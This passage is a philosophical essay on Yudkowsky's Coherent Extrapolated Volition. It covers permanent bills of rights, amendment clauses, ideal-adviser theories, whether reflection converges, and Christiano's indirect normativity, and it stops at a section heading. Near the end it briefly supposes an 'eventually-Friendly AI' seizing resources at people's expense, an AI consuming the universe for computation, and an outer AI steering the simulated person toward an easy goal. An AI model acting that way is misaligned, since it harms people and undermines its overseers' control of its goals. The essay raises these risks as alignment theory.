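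Yudkowsky makes a stronger promise in the 2004 essay, where he writes, "If we scream, the rules change". Changing the rules before a predictable scream requires only a good forecast, but changing them in response to an actual one seems to give real people some power over a running system. The second reading also fits his June 2004 statement that the AI has no constant utility function. He doesn't explain how the AI would detect people's objections or how strong they would have to be. Still, the promise counts against the third premise as a general description of CEV, since the premise may hold for some successors and fail for others.

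### A bill of rights that lasts forever

Yudkowsky's own guess about the successor leaves less open than that promise does. He expects it to contain a bill of rights "ruling out deadly darknesses". He adds that the bill might bind every later system that humankind votes for, "forever, even if we change our minds later". He suggests that the people who shape the successor might dare to command the far future in this way because they would rather destroy themselves than let certain things happen.

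Suppose extrapolated humanity agrees that nobody may ever deny a person treatment for ageing. By 2600, people want to limit lives to three hundred years to make room for more children. The system refuses, even though these people have argued about it for centuries and are better informed than anyone alive when the system started.

Ord raised a similar puzzle in 2008. A person might approve of changing from one set of values to a second, and then from the second to a third, even though she would have rejected the third while she held the first. The puzzle is whether two good changes have then added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky seems to accept that progress looks like this, and remarks that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. But a permanent bill of rights would let the first set of values block the third, even though people had approved of every step in between.

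It is also hard to reconcile with another passage of the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky writes that some key decisions belong to people now living but are "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". He might reply that a few horrors are bad enough to justify an exception. But somebody has to write the list, and he declines to because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. Extrapolated humanity would presumably do much better. Yet even if each right it chose had an independent 99% chance of being correct, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one of the ten was a mistake (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096), and nobody could ever remove it.

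All this is a guess about what people would choose, so it doesn't prove that CEV must end in permanent rules. But it does show that CEV need not stay open just because it is a procedure. A trial is also a procedure, and it can end in an irreversible sentence such as execution.

### The amendment clause

Even if extrapolation determines a single output, that output can be an institution that goes on changing. The framers of the United States Constitution included a clause in 1787 on how to amend it, but they did not determine the amendment Americans adopted under that clause in 1920 to stop the states from denying women the vote.

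Someone who gives this reply can accept the first two premises of the numbered argument but denies the second half of the third. If the output is an instruction to do what an assembly decides, the system acts on the output *by* acting on what people later say. The conclusion then fails too, at least if "outcome" means the course of human history, because the start has specified a set of rules under which people can make very different histories.

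As a point of logic, I see no answer to this.

The reply shows that a fixed rule, a fixed base and a determined output can still leave the future open, but not that CEV would produce such an output. Nothing in the initial dynamic requires an amendment clause, and Yudkowsky deliberately leaves that choice to extrapolated humanity. A defender who uses this reply is therefore relying on a forecast of what people would want.

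The details of the amendment clause matter as well. Amending the American constitution requires three-quarters of the states to agree, so 13 of the present 50 can block any change. Its amendment clause also says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. If the first output set a similar threshold for changing the rules on life extension, it would favor whichever policy came first.

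People can also replace a human constitution by breaking its rules, which might not be possible with a CEV successor. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to a change, but the framers of the US Constitution declared that nine of the thirteen would be enough. They succeeded because nobody could enforce the old rule. If a superintelligence enforced the successor's amendment clause, people could change the system only in the ways the clause allowed.

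### Fixed questions with changing answers

Another reply is that the programmers fix only a question, and that a fixed question can have different answers at different times. For example, the answer to "Who is the oldest person alive?" changes every few years. On this view the second premise is false, because the rule and the base do not determine a single output for all time.

Whether this works depends on what makes the answer change. In LessWrong's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade. The answer changed because the refrigerator didn't contain what she thought it did, while her wishes stayed the same. CEV can easily allow for such changes. If a new disease appeared in 2090, the machine might have to do something quite different to serve the same extrapolated wishes.

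In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes the question behind "should" as a long list that includes how to save his people, how everyone can have more fun and how people can get more control over their own lives. A machine can't answer questions like these with one blueprint drawn up at the start. The answer to the question about control might even be that the machine should leave people alone. In the 2004 essay, he says he intends CEV to extrapolate his own process of "chipping away at the question", and he thinks it unlikely that this process will end in a single grand theory.

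The reply therefore works against a crude version of the second premise, in which the first run settles the whole future in advance. It is much weaker against the claim that the start fixes the standard by which the machine judges every later situation. The answer to "Who is the oldest person alive?" changes because the question is about whoever is alive when someone asks it. Yudkowsky built his theory of rightness to exclude that kind of dependence on the asker, which is why the pill doesn't make murder right. If the base stays as it was at the start, the woman born in 2120 affects the answer in the same way as the lemonade, as a fact the machine has to take into account. If the first generation cares about her a great deal, the machine will look after her well, but her wishes will count only as far as the first generation wanted them to.

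## The idealization conditions and what they decide in advance

If starting the system fixes a standard for judging every later situation, the four idealization conditions contain most of that standard. Programmers have to turn each condition into code, and several reasonable ways of doing so may lead to different answers about, say, life extension. By picking one, the programmers would decide part of what Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity. This is true even though the conditions sound harmless, since few people want to be ignorant, slow, or worse than they wish they were.

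Philosophers debated such conditions long before 2004. The simplest theory holds that something is good for you if you desire it. This fails when you want to drink a glass of bleach because you think it is water. Richard Brandt (1979) appealed instead to what you would desire if you were fully informed. But a fully informed you would not want to look up cinema times, having no need to, even though looking them up may be what you should do. Peter Railton (1986) avoids this problem by asking what your informed self would want your *actual* self to want. Rosati (1995) calls these views "Ideal Advisor" theories. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that your good must connect with what can motivate you and that your informed motives are better than your uninformed ones.

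Muehlhauser and Williamson apply this debate to CEV in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They reason that a machine can hardly extrapolate humanity without at least partly extrapolating individuals, so objections to ideal advisers may carry over. But they think CEV differs in an important way, because an ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for a person and has to be right in every case, while CEV only has to help a machine find out what is good for people accurately enough to produce a decent world. Yudkowsky can't rely on this difference as much as they do, because he also uses extrapolated volition to explain what "right" means, and that definition has to make sense even if a machine could be useful while approximating it badly.

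### Judging lives that nobody could live together

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. He started from the claims that you can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias.

Rosati makes a similar point, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to do fairly, because eating one doesn't change your tastes. Choosing fairly between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because you would also be choosing whether to develop or stifle the sensibilities you need to appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

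Suppose the adviser tries the lives one after another, sixty years as a nun and then sixty as a professional gambler. Unlike most gamblers, she will experience the casino as a former nun. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, along with hundreds of others, may be very different from living it. The process might also drive her mad. Requiring her to stay sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to you to judge what is good for you would go mad too.

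To avoid the amnesia, Muehlhauser and Williamson borrow an idea from Bostrom. The machine simulates many versions of you, starting from different times in your life and developing along different paths, and some of them sit in a parliament where they vote and trade. This also answers Sobel's complaint that your outlook changes with age, so you would have many advisers who disagree. Yudkowsky appears to have commented on the post that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the hardware can model.

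A parliament still needs rules for choosing its members. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of the lives you could lead would drive you insane, a parliament chosen at random might be mostly insane. And no member will have lived all the other lives, so each may misjudge what the others found valuable.

In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on LessWrong, the writer Gwern replies more simply that Sobel's argument depends on a judge who never makes mistakes. No moral theory could meet that demand, and without it the adviser can have incomplete information and occasionally contradict herself. A commenter adds that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head as bald or not. Both replies suit CEV. If the nun's life and the gambler's are incomparable, the comparison will produce spread, and the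 machine is supposed to leave such matters open. Sobel's argument then limits how much CEV can determine but does not make it incoherent.

Yudkowsky's comment also rejects the assumption that you judge a life best by living it. A version of him who was addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want the machine to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants it to judge the addict's experience by his *current* values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might later acquire. This seems right for heroin, but becoming a parent also gives people overpowering desires they did not have before and could not fully imagine, and many parents think they learned something. The programmers would have to decide which experiences teach people about value and which merely change what they want.

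Sobel's last worry is that the ideal self, used to a superb existence, may conclude that you would be better off dead, as people might conclude about themselves after a severe brain injury. Yudkowsky suspects that the problem comes from a known quirk of human judgment. People evaluate changes relative to where they stand, and losses typically weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Suppose the ideal life scores 100 and yours scores 20. To the ideal self, your life is a loss of 80, which weighs as much as a gain of at least 160. Measured from zero, your life is worth 20, and improving it to 30 would be good.

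He proposes that the machine convert these relative judgments into judgments of outcomes, then give the idealized self an accurate model of you so she knows what *you* would experience as a gain. He adds that the machine needs to do something like this anyway, because relative judgments can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Muehlhauser and Williamson are less confident that their parliament could handle the problem. Another commenter thinks an ideal self would advise raising you to her level, since the machine has already worked out how to do that.

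Yudkowsky's repair is sensible, but it treats caring more about what you already have as an error to remove. Some people would agree if someone explained this to them, but others would say that loyalty to their own home or language is one of their values. Yudkowsky himself had warned in June 2004 against forcing human decisions into a ranking of outcomes.

### An adviser who is no longer you

Rosati also questions why you should listen to an ideal adviser, even if one is possible. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and an empathetic adviser will want her to be gentler. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin's analogy is that someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

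Railton's appeal to advice doesn't fully solve this. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) explains why with an example of two neighbours. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if your informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for you, it doesn't follow that hard work is good for you. The theory needs an adviser with good will towards you, which means wanting what is good for you, but the theory was supposed to define what is good for you.

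For CEV, this is more an engineering problem than a logical one. The programmers must somehow make the extrapolated people care about the actual ones. A commenter on the post by Muehlhauser and Williamson imagines members of the parliament who keep debating to prolong their own existence, or who decide that you aren't really them and vote to make your life as amusing as possible.

Shemmer proposes restricting your informed self's advice to what you could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps because someone you have good reason to trust could see the justification. Suppose your informed self converts to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. He now wants you to convert too, but you could reasonably reject any reason he gives.

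Yudkowsky has something similar in mind when he measures distance. Between friends, he thinks, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He allows a machine to go further than a friend may, but he would hand the world to a volition he could not understand only if he could understand the reason for doing so. Otherwise, he writes, it is hard to remember why he cares. This is CEV's best protection against Rosati's objection, but his correction to the essay made the rules that weaken distant instructions optional, so the first rule may not contain this protection. Arbital's wording also gives people everything the AI knows, which makes the gap between the two selves about as wide as it could be.

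Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can be good for you only if you are capable of caring about it. Rosati grants that you can treat your informed self as an authority if that self's standpoint addresses the concerns that made you want a better view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that your personal ideals are part of what motivates you now. The blunt woman may admire considerate people, and if so, she already has a reason to listen to her informed self. This reply fits CEV because the third condition starts from the person each of us wishes to be, but it doesn't apply to a woman who has no such wish.

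### Why charge the watch?

If things are valuable because we want them, it is not obvious why we should improve our wants first. The philosopher David Enoch made this point in 2005 with an example that a commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes. You keep your watch charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct, and you would have no reason to charge it.

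Fred's diamond is an easy case because it is in box B whatever Fred thinks, so correcting his belief makes it match the facts. But suppose Fred has to choose between mercy and honour. If his informed preference tracks a truth about which matters more, the machine has a reason to inform him, but someone then has to explain what that truth is. If his preference creates the truth, his present preference seems to do so just as well as his informed one.

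The best reply is that people themselves want the improvement. Fred never wanted box A for its own sake, and would be annoyed with a machine that took him at his word. Yudkowsky notes that we can want things we don't want to want, or wouldn't want to want if we knew more. On this view, Fred's own wants give us the reason to idealize him, so we don't need an independent standard for his values.

The reply works only for idealizations that people want. A devout woman may want to know where diamonds are but prefer to follow her church on moral questions rather than first find out what fifty years of study would do to her faith. Her wishes then give the machine no reason to include that study in its idealization of her.

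### Extrapolating a model in place of a person

These objections assume that the idealized self is at least a person. A machine would extrapolate a model of a person, and in late 2022 a critic of CEV published four thought experiments about the difference.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a clear goal, a planner and a map of the house. We apply two of the conditions, knowing more and thinking faster, by giving it a floor plan of the whole Earth and a much faster planner. It will try to clean every floor on the planet without ever considering whether clean floors matter. More knowledge and faster thinking therefore don't change values unless the mind has some mechanism that lets them. People seem to have one, since a lifelong conformist can come to see convention as less important instead of just getting better at conforming. The programmers would need to know what this mechanism is, or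 they might leave it out of the model.

Suppose another machine extrapolates a person properly and then acts on what she would *dream* about. Nobody would trust it, but dreams and desires both occur in a mind, so someone has to explain why the machine should act on the desires. Yudkowsky faced a similar choice when he distinguished what people would want from what they would decide. Most people will agree that either is better than dreams, but choosing between wants and decisions already affects the result, as in the case of Anna's flat.

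The critic then imagines using his own tweets to build a table of how often each word follows another, and extrapolating that table. The table is too crude for extrapolation to produce wisdom. A modern language model trained on everything a person ever wrote would be far better, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. If the model has too little, its extrapolated advice may be nonsense, and people who expect real wisdom to look alien might not notice.

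Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the attempt should fail early and harmlessly if the machine can't predict human moral judgments. That test would catch the table of tweets. It might not catch a model that predicts all your judgments this year but is wrong about how fifty years of experience would change them, because nobody has a real fifty-year extrapolation to compare it with.

In the last thought experiment, scientists in a world where they believe in astrology build a simulation in which to extrapolate people. They keep adjusting it until it reproduces the influence of the planets, which they regard as common sense. The extrapolated people live there for ages and come out convinced that astrology is true. Something similar could happen with life extension. If the builders assume that very long lives become unbearable, they may treat any simulation with happy 400-year-olds as faulty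 and correct it. The simulated people will then advise against life extension, apparently from experience.

Arbital suggests that programmers could ask an earlier AI to work out what they mean by wisdom. The critic replies that if the programmers have no clear idea of how wisdom grows, the AI will find none in their heads. A commenter still defends the indirect approach, arguing that each well-made layer makes some progress and that writing down goodness directly would amount to taking over the world with your own values. Both have a point. The thought experiments show that choices that look technical settle many of the moral questions, but they don't show that extrapolation is impossible.

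### Knowing more

The first condition requires the programmers to separate beliefs from values, which people don't always keep apart. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that when Fred learns no such beings exist, his wish to stop hating survives and even grows stronger. But a different Fred might have cared about hatred only because he thought it would keep him from becoming such a being, and he would lose the wish when he learned the truth. A machine can in principle find out which of these is true of Fred. The harder cases are people who never separated their beliefs from their values, such as a believer who can't say whether she would still think killing was wrong if there were no God.

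Some things people value also depend on not knowing. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out that you wouldn't watch a film you already knew, and that curiosity fades when there is nothing left to find out. A commenter answers the film example by noting that the machine works out what your informed self would want for *you*, and that people often recommend films they don't want to see again.

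In the post's harder example, a hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, but with a different upbringing he might have been a vegetarian mathematician. The mathematician could advise the hunter to enjoy his hunting, or to put down his spear and learn to read. Either piece of advice might be well informed and kind. Which one he gives depends on how much he defers to the hunter's present way of life, and the "knew more" condition doesn't settle that.

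### Thinking faster

If Fred thinks longer, he finds an easier way to get the same banana, using three ropes and a teddy bear, so thinking longer is plainly an improvement. But Yudkowsky extends the condition, "arbitrarily" by his own account, to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons for a person's existing mental processes. Someone must then decide which processes to enhance. If the machine multiplies Fred's capacity for abstract argument by a thousand and leaves his affection for his sister unchanged, he may accept conclusions about her that he would now find monstrous. If it enhances both, it needs some account of what a thousand times more affection would be.

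Removing people's limits may also remove some of their reasons. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limits these theories idealize away help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". A person with forty years left has to choose between careers and may be proud of having stuck to one. A simulated mind that can think for a million years might regard the same choice as trivial, but that would be a poor reason to tell the person that the choice doesn't matter.

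It can also be hard to distinguish a correction from a loss. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes someone who would have cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate). After studying game theory, he starts to betray people. A commenter replies that nothing in game theory tells you to stop caring about the other player, so he has only confused himself. That is plausible, but to count the change as confusion, the machine has to identify his earlier concern for the other player as a value and not just a bad strategy.

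### Which part of you edits the rest

The third condition involves the most obvious value judgment, because people are divided about who they want to be. Fred's volition spares Steve because Fred's moral beliefs, hopes for himself and likely regret all count against his hatred.

Fred might instead have been raised to believe that honour obliges him to kill Steve, who killed his brother. In this case he also pities Steve, is ashamed of it, and hopes to become a harder man. If the machine reduces his pity, he is horrified at his earlier weakness. His belief, his hope and his horror now all count in favour of killing Steve.

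In both cases, the condition gives Fred's stated ideals priority over his feelings. Most readers will be glad of this in the first case and appalled in the second. A defender can say that the second Fred would abandon his code of honour if he knew more, and perhaps he would. But then Steve is safe because of the first condition, knowing more, and the third would still have worked against him.

Programmers could fix the example by telling the machine to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. Yudkowsky considers this and replies that humans decided compassion is good and hatred bad by using their ability to judge. He wants to build that ability into the dynamic instead of the conclusions people reach with it. This avoids one kind of interference, but both Freds have the ability to judge, and they reach opposite conclusions with it.

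The outcome of extrapolation depends on what people's ideals are. Yudkowsky guesses that most people do wish to be better, though he calls his evidence for this "worthless reasoning". He also writes that extrapolation seeks out the light in human nature, but adds that he isn't sure about that.

### Growing up together

Real people grow up among bullies and advertisers as well as friends. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and says it may exclude other forces as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash television. Without such a filter, fifty simulated years might make people worse. But whoever builds the filter has to decide which influences count as growing up.

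Even if everyone in the simulated society is kind and honest, the outcome may depend on how much contact communities have with each other. Take a religious community of ten thousand people who live mostly among themselves. If the machine has them grow up in constant conversation with eight billion others, their way of life may disappear within two simulated generations. If it lets communities keep some distance, the same beliefs may last for centuries. Members would disagree about which of these counts as "growing up together". Arbital leaves out the "growing up together" condition, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a person who considers "all the arguments" still has to hear them from someone.

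Yudkowsky expects the conditions to bring people closer together, for example because knowing more settles disputes about facts and thinking faster gets rid of bad plans. He also compares people's wishes to light waves. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loves everyone, add up like the waves in a laser. The comparison works for mutual hatreds but not for a hatred that nearly everyone shares. If 99% of people despised the remaining 1%, their wishes would also add up, so the conditions themselves would have to remove the hatred.

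He would also let the machine search for a version of the rule that produces agreement, though he insists that the search be small. The machine could vary how far it extrapolates and try two different orders of evaluation. If neither worked, it would have to conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense. He suggests that a Last Judge look at the answer. Still, if people agreed after thirty simulated years but not after ten, the machine would use the thirty-year versions, so it would have chosen how mature people should be partly by what makes them agree.

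### Letting people choose how to be idealized

Yudkowsky anticipated the complaint that the conditions contain someone's values. He defined CEV so that the machine extrapolates people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". If people dislike the programmers' version of growing up together, for example, the machine extrapolates that objection too, so people could correct the conditions the programmers started with.

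He also saw a limit to this. On the SL4 list, Samantha Atkins had asked whether a rare individual's vision might be better than everyone's combined, and might be what most people would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answered that the machine has to take its definition of "wiser" from people as they are. It can't define wisdom as whatever your wiser self says it is, because finding that self already requires a definition of wisdom. To show the circularity, he invented the word "flongy" and pointed out that you can't define it by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier.

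His solution is to start lower down, with the definition of wisdom you would give if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the question again from there. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". He dislikes the shortcut of giving extra weight to wise and kind people, which he thinks smacks of disenfranchisement. If the programmers chose the criteria for wisdom, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

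This improves on a fixed list of conditions, but the climb still has to start from some version of them. The machine could ask the second Fred, who is torn between honour and pity, which of the two should have authority over the other. If it has first strengthened his sense of honour, he will probably choose honour, and if it has first strengthened his pity, he may choose pity. Each version of Fred approves of the way the machine produced him. Letting people choose how to be idealized removes the conditions that they reject on reflection, but it doesn't settle which to use when two conditions each produce people who approve of them. Whether more rounds would lead the two versions of Fred to agree depends partly on the order of the steps.

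The programmers' influence depends on the question. Every sensible version of the conditions gives Fred box B, and almost any version will keep humanity from being turned into paperclips. Different versions give different answers as the extrapolation moves further from what people want now, for example on how far to preserve a community that would dissolve on contact with others. Who wrote the conditions therefore matters much less if the machine acts only on the easy questions than if it also acts on the hard ones, which the first draft may decide. A chosen successor can drop that draft, but the people who choose the successor will already have been idealized in the programmers' way.

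Yudkowsky accepts that some of this is unavoidable. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he writes. He suggests that the machine might extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of the possible starting rules, to see whether one is clearly best. If several are equally good by their own standards, his response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up in a Nice Place to Live.

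## Whether the extrapolation ends, and whether it ends in one place

More rounds of reflection would bring the two versions of Fred together only if both were moving toward the same values. They might instead settle on different values, or never settle. Defenders of CEV often assume that each person would settle on some set of values, given enough time and resources to reflect. Nobody has tested this hypothesis about human minds over anything longer than a human life.

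Whether CEV is a fixed endpoint or an ongoing process depends partly on whether people's extrapolated values settle, and whether they settle in one place. If everyone's values, including those of people not yet born, would settle in the same place whatever path they took, running the extrapolation once would give the same result as running it every fifty years. If values don't settle, the extrapolation can still produce a result, but only because somebody decided when it should stop.

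### Four ways reflection could go

Suppose one round of reflection consists of ten simulated years of study, argument and new experience. Maria goes through one round after another. The machine records how much she thinks strangers' interests should count compared with her own children's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as much). The numbers are made up to illustrate four things that could happen.

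Her values might settle at the same fixed point whatever she read first. If each round moves them half the remaining distance to 0.6, they will be within a thousandth of it after ten rounds, whether they started at 0 or at 1.

They might settle at one of several fixed points. Suppose each round moves her halfway to 0.2 if she is below 0.5, and halfway to 0.8 if she is above it. If she starts at 0.49, she ends up putting her family far ahead of everyone else. But one good conversation before the first round could move her to 0.51, and she would then end up close to impartial.

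They might cycle. After ten years of working for strangers, Maria sees what she has missed at home and drops from 0.7 to 0.3. After ten years at home, she is ashamed of how little she has done for anyone else and goes back to 0.7. She has a reason for each change, but the changes never stop.

Or Maria's values might keep changing without limit, and a scale from 0 to 1 is too short to show that. She might come to care about animals, then about minds made of software, then about things she now has no word for, and each change might lead to another.

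She could also be in different cases on different subjects. She might reject torture after every round but go back and forth about her children forever. That would help CEV, which needs only answers to particular questions, not a complete set of final values.

### Shrinking steps

People seem to change less as they get older, but that doesn't rule out endless change. Most of us revise our values more between fifteen and twenty-five than between fifty-five and sixty-five. Yet each round of reflection could move a person less than the one before without bringing her close to a final set of values.

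She needn't be. As an illustration, let the first round move her values by 1, and measure how far they have moved in total. If each round moves them half as far as the last, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which never exceeds 2. Now suppose that the nth round moves them by 1/n, always in the same direction:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

These steps also shrink, but their total has no upper bound. It is about 2.9 after 10 rounds, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million, and it takes nearly two trillion rounds to reach double that.

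An observer would find it very hard to tell that the second person had not settled. Suppose the machine stops as soon as a round moves someone by less than a thousandth. It stops the first person at about 1.999 and the second at about 7.5. If the threshold is a millionth instead, the first person's result barely changes, but the second person's rises to 14.4. The second person's result therefore depends mostly on the threshold the programmers chose, whereas the first person's reveals something about her values.

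A person can endorse every small change in their values and still never reach an endpoint. The slowing of value change in real people is weak evidence that the extrapolation would end, because some of it probably comes from ageing brains and from having fewer years left to make a change worthwhile. The idealization removes both causes.

The order of the steps can also matter. If every second step goes backwards (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …), the total settles at about 0.69. If two backward steps follow each forward one (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), the person still takes every step exactly once, but the total settles at about 0.35. This is a well-known property of some infinite series. People don't add up arguments like fractions, but the example shows that hearing every argument eventually is not enough to rule out path dependence.

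### Steady states and endless loops

To avoid defining wisdom circularly, Yudkowsky has the machine ask Fred for a definition, then ask the slightly wiser Fred for a better one, and so on. He writes that the evaluation cannot be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state".

Simple arithmetic shows the difference between recursion and iteration. Suppose you want a number that equals 1 plus half of itself. Iteration starts with 0 and applies the rule repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the answer, 2. Recursion fails here because it would have to start by halving the answer, which you don't have yet.

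This works for some rules but not for others, even when a steady state exists. The rule "1 minus the number" has a steady state at 0.5, but starting from 0 you get 1, then 0, then 1 again for ever. The rule "twice the number plus 1" has a steady state at −1, but starting from 0 you get 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep moving away from it. Yudkowsky's remark therefore avoids a circular definition of wisdom, but gives no reason to think that Fred's definitions will stop changing.

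When someone asked Yudkowsky whether his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wants, he asked what the recursion's base case would be. If all people wanted only what other people wanted, the machine would have nothing to extrapolate. He has a similar worry that people who consult their extrapolated volitions instead of thinking for themselves may one day get back the answer that asking is the only procedure they know.

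The same problem arises with the "infinite recursion" Yudkowsky was still pondering in 2004, in which the machine's output and its forecast of the future depend on each other. An obvious way to look for a consistent output is to guess one, forecast the world that would result, extrapolate what people would want given that forecast, and use the result as the next guess. If two outputs are consistent, as when people approve of whichever life-extension policy they grew up with, the first guess may determine which one this process reaches.

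There may also be no consistent answer. Suppose people who had the treatments would come to regret the crowding, and people who didn't have them would come to regret the deaths. The machine would then alternate between permitting the treatments and forbidding them. This is muddle on the scale of a civilization, like wanting the banana only when you don't have it. Doing nothing wouldn't end the cycle, because people could regret the consequences of that too.

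### Why self-consistency is a weak test

Even a rule that settles might settle in more than one place. Yudkowsky writes that different classes of satisfactory first rules may fall into different "self-consistent attractors", or may all reach essentially the same endpoint. An attractor is a state that anything starting within a certain region moves toward. It is self-consistent if the machine, using the rule to choose a successor, chooses the same rule again.

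Bad rules can easily pass a test of self-consistency. In a family where the eldest child decides everything, the eldest, if asked who should decide, may well answer that the eldest should. Thorough brainwashing would also pass if it left the victim grateful. A later finding of self-consistency therefore can't show that the first rule was satisfactory.

Convergence wouldn't be enough, either. Suppose a machine gives people such intense bliss that anyone who tries it comes to regard time inside it as the highest good. If the extrapolation lets people try everything, they might all converge on the machine. They would say they had discovered how good the experience was, while their present selves might call it addiction.

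Yudkowsky does not mind that something very small might decide between attractors. He says the human future may depend on a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, and suggests that Greg Egan may be responsible for the next billion years, because his novel *Diaspora* started Yudkowsky thinking about volition. Nobody can foresee the bird's effect on history, but if the programmers can predict that one draft leads to a world of hermits and another to a single great commune, they are choosing between those worlds when they choose a draft.

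People's wish to improve themselves could reduce or increase the number of places where they might end up. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person. But if she is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may affect millions of her other decisions.

Moral philosophers know these problems from reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) compares CEV's repeated reflection to it. The comparison is fair, but it gives little reason to expect that CEV would reach a single, fixed endpoint. John Rawls, who introduced the term, doubted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that anyone could reach the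 ideal version of this state, because nobody can examine every possible view and every relevant argument. He added that an equilibrium may not be stable, since a new case can upset it. He also raised the possibility that the equilibrium a person reaches, if she reaches one, depends on her first judgments or on the course of her reflection, but he declined to speculate further.

Rawls could leave this open because he was offering arguments to readers, who could go on disagreeing with him. But a machine with the power to shape the future has to act, or refrain from acting, before anyone has finished reflecting.

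### A definition that nobody has to finish

A machine might be able to use the result of a very long reflection without carrying out the reflection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed a goal defined by such a result in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

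The programmers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it spends centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's utility function is whatever function the brain comes up with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition picks out a single number, although computing it exactly would be extremely hard.

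The AI is supposed to estimate the answer in the same way. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal on LessWrong, one commenter points out that the AI needs only to reason about what the process would probably return. Another replies that in practice the AI might need to run the process, and might consume the universe to get enough computing power. The approach also assumes that there is an answer to estimate, as there is when someone estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Nobody can estimate the last digit of pi, because pi doesn't have one.

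In Christiano's version, the simulated person has to produce an answer at some point, but commenters doubted that he could be trusted to do so. With unlimited computing power and complete control of his surroundings, he might start by making himself an attractive companion and then put off the moral problem indefinitely. One commenter compared him to someone locked in a box for life to work out whether someone named Brad should have his cancer cured. Such a prisoner might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Others worried that his first decisions about his surroundings could have chaotic effects on everything later, or that he would have to keep his own values from drifting while organizing a society of helpers.

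Christiano expected the person to make his surroundings pleasant and create colleagues, perhaps copies of himself. He granted that the person's values might change along the way. For instance, someone who learns that he is in a hypothetical situation may change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

The proposal suggests a way to break the loop between output and forecast. One commenter worries that the outer AI could influence the simulated person to choose a goal that is easy to achieve, and another replies that the process should take no input from that AI. If CEV worked this way, its output would no longer depend on a forecast of its own effects, but the people reflecting would be choosing for a world they couldn't observe.

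The machine must also decide how to behave during a long reflection. Commenters in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a machine that will act well once it understands its goal, but may seize resources at people's expense until then. If the reflection never ends, that period may never end either. The proposal's answer is that a machine can have sound beliefs about a goal long before it knows the goal exactly. We can already guess that centuries of reflection won't lead to recommending torture, and a machine that reasons as well as we do can guess this too.

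One critic objects that we predict the result from our experience of people, which the formal definition might not contain. Suppose the definition included the brain scan only in scrambled form. We would still expect the result to condemn torture, but a machine that couldn't unscramble the scan couldn't infer this from the definition alone. This is less of a problem for CEV, whose dynamic already uses what the AI knows about people and the world.

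The machine might also avoid needing a finished ranking of possible worlds by estimating how good each action would seem after reflection. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says it isn't clear that maximizing the value of actions is a satisfactory alternative to maximizing the value of the resulting world. Even if it is, each judgment about an action would still need its own stopping point for reflection.

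### When to stop

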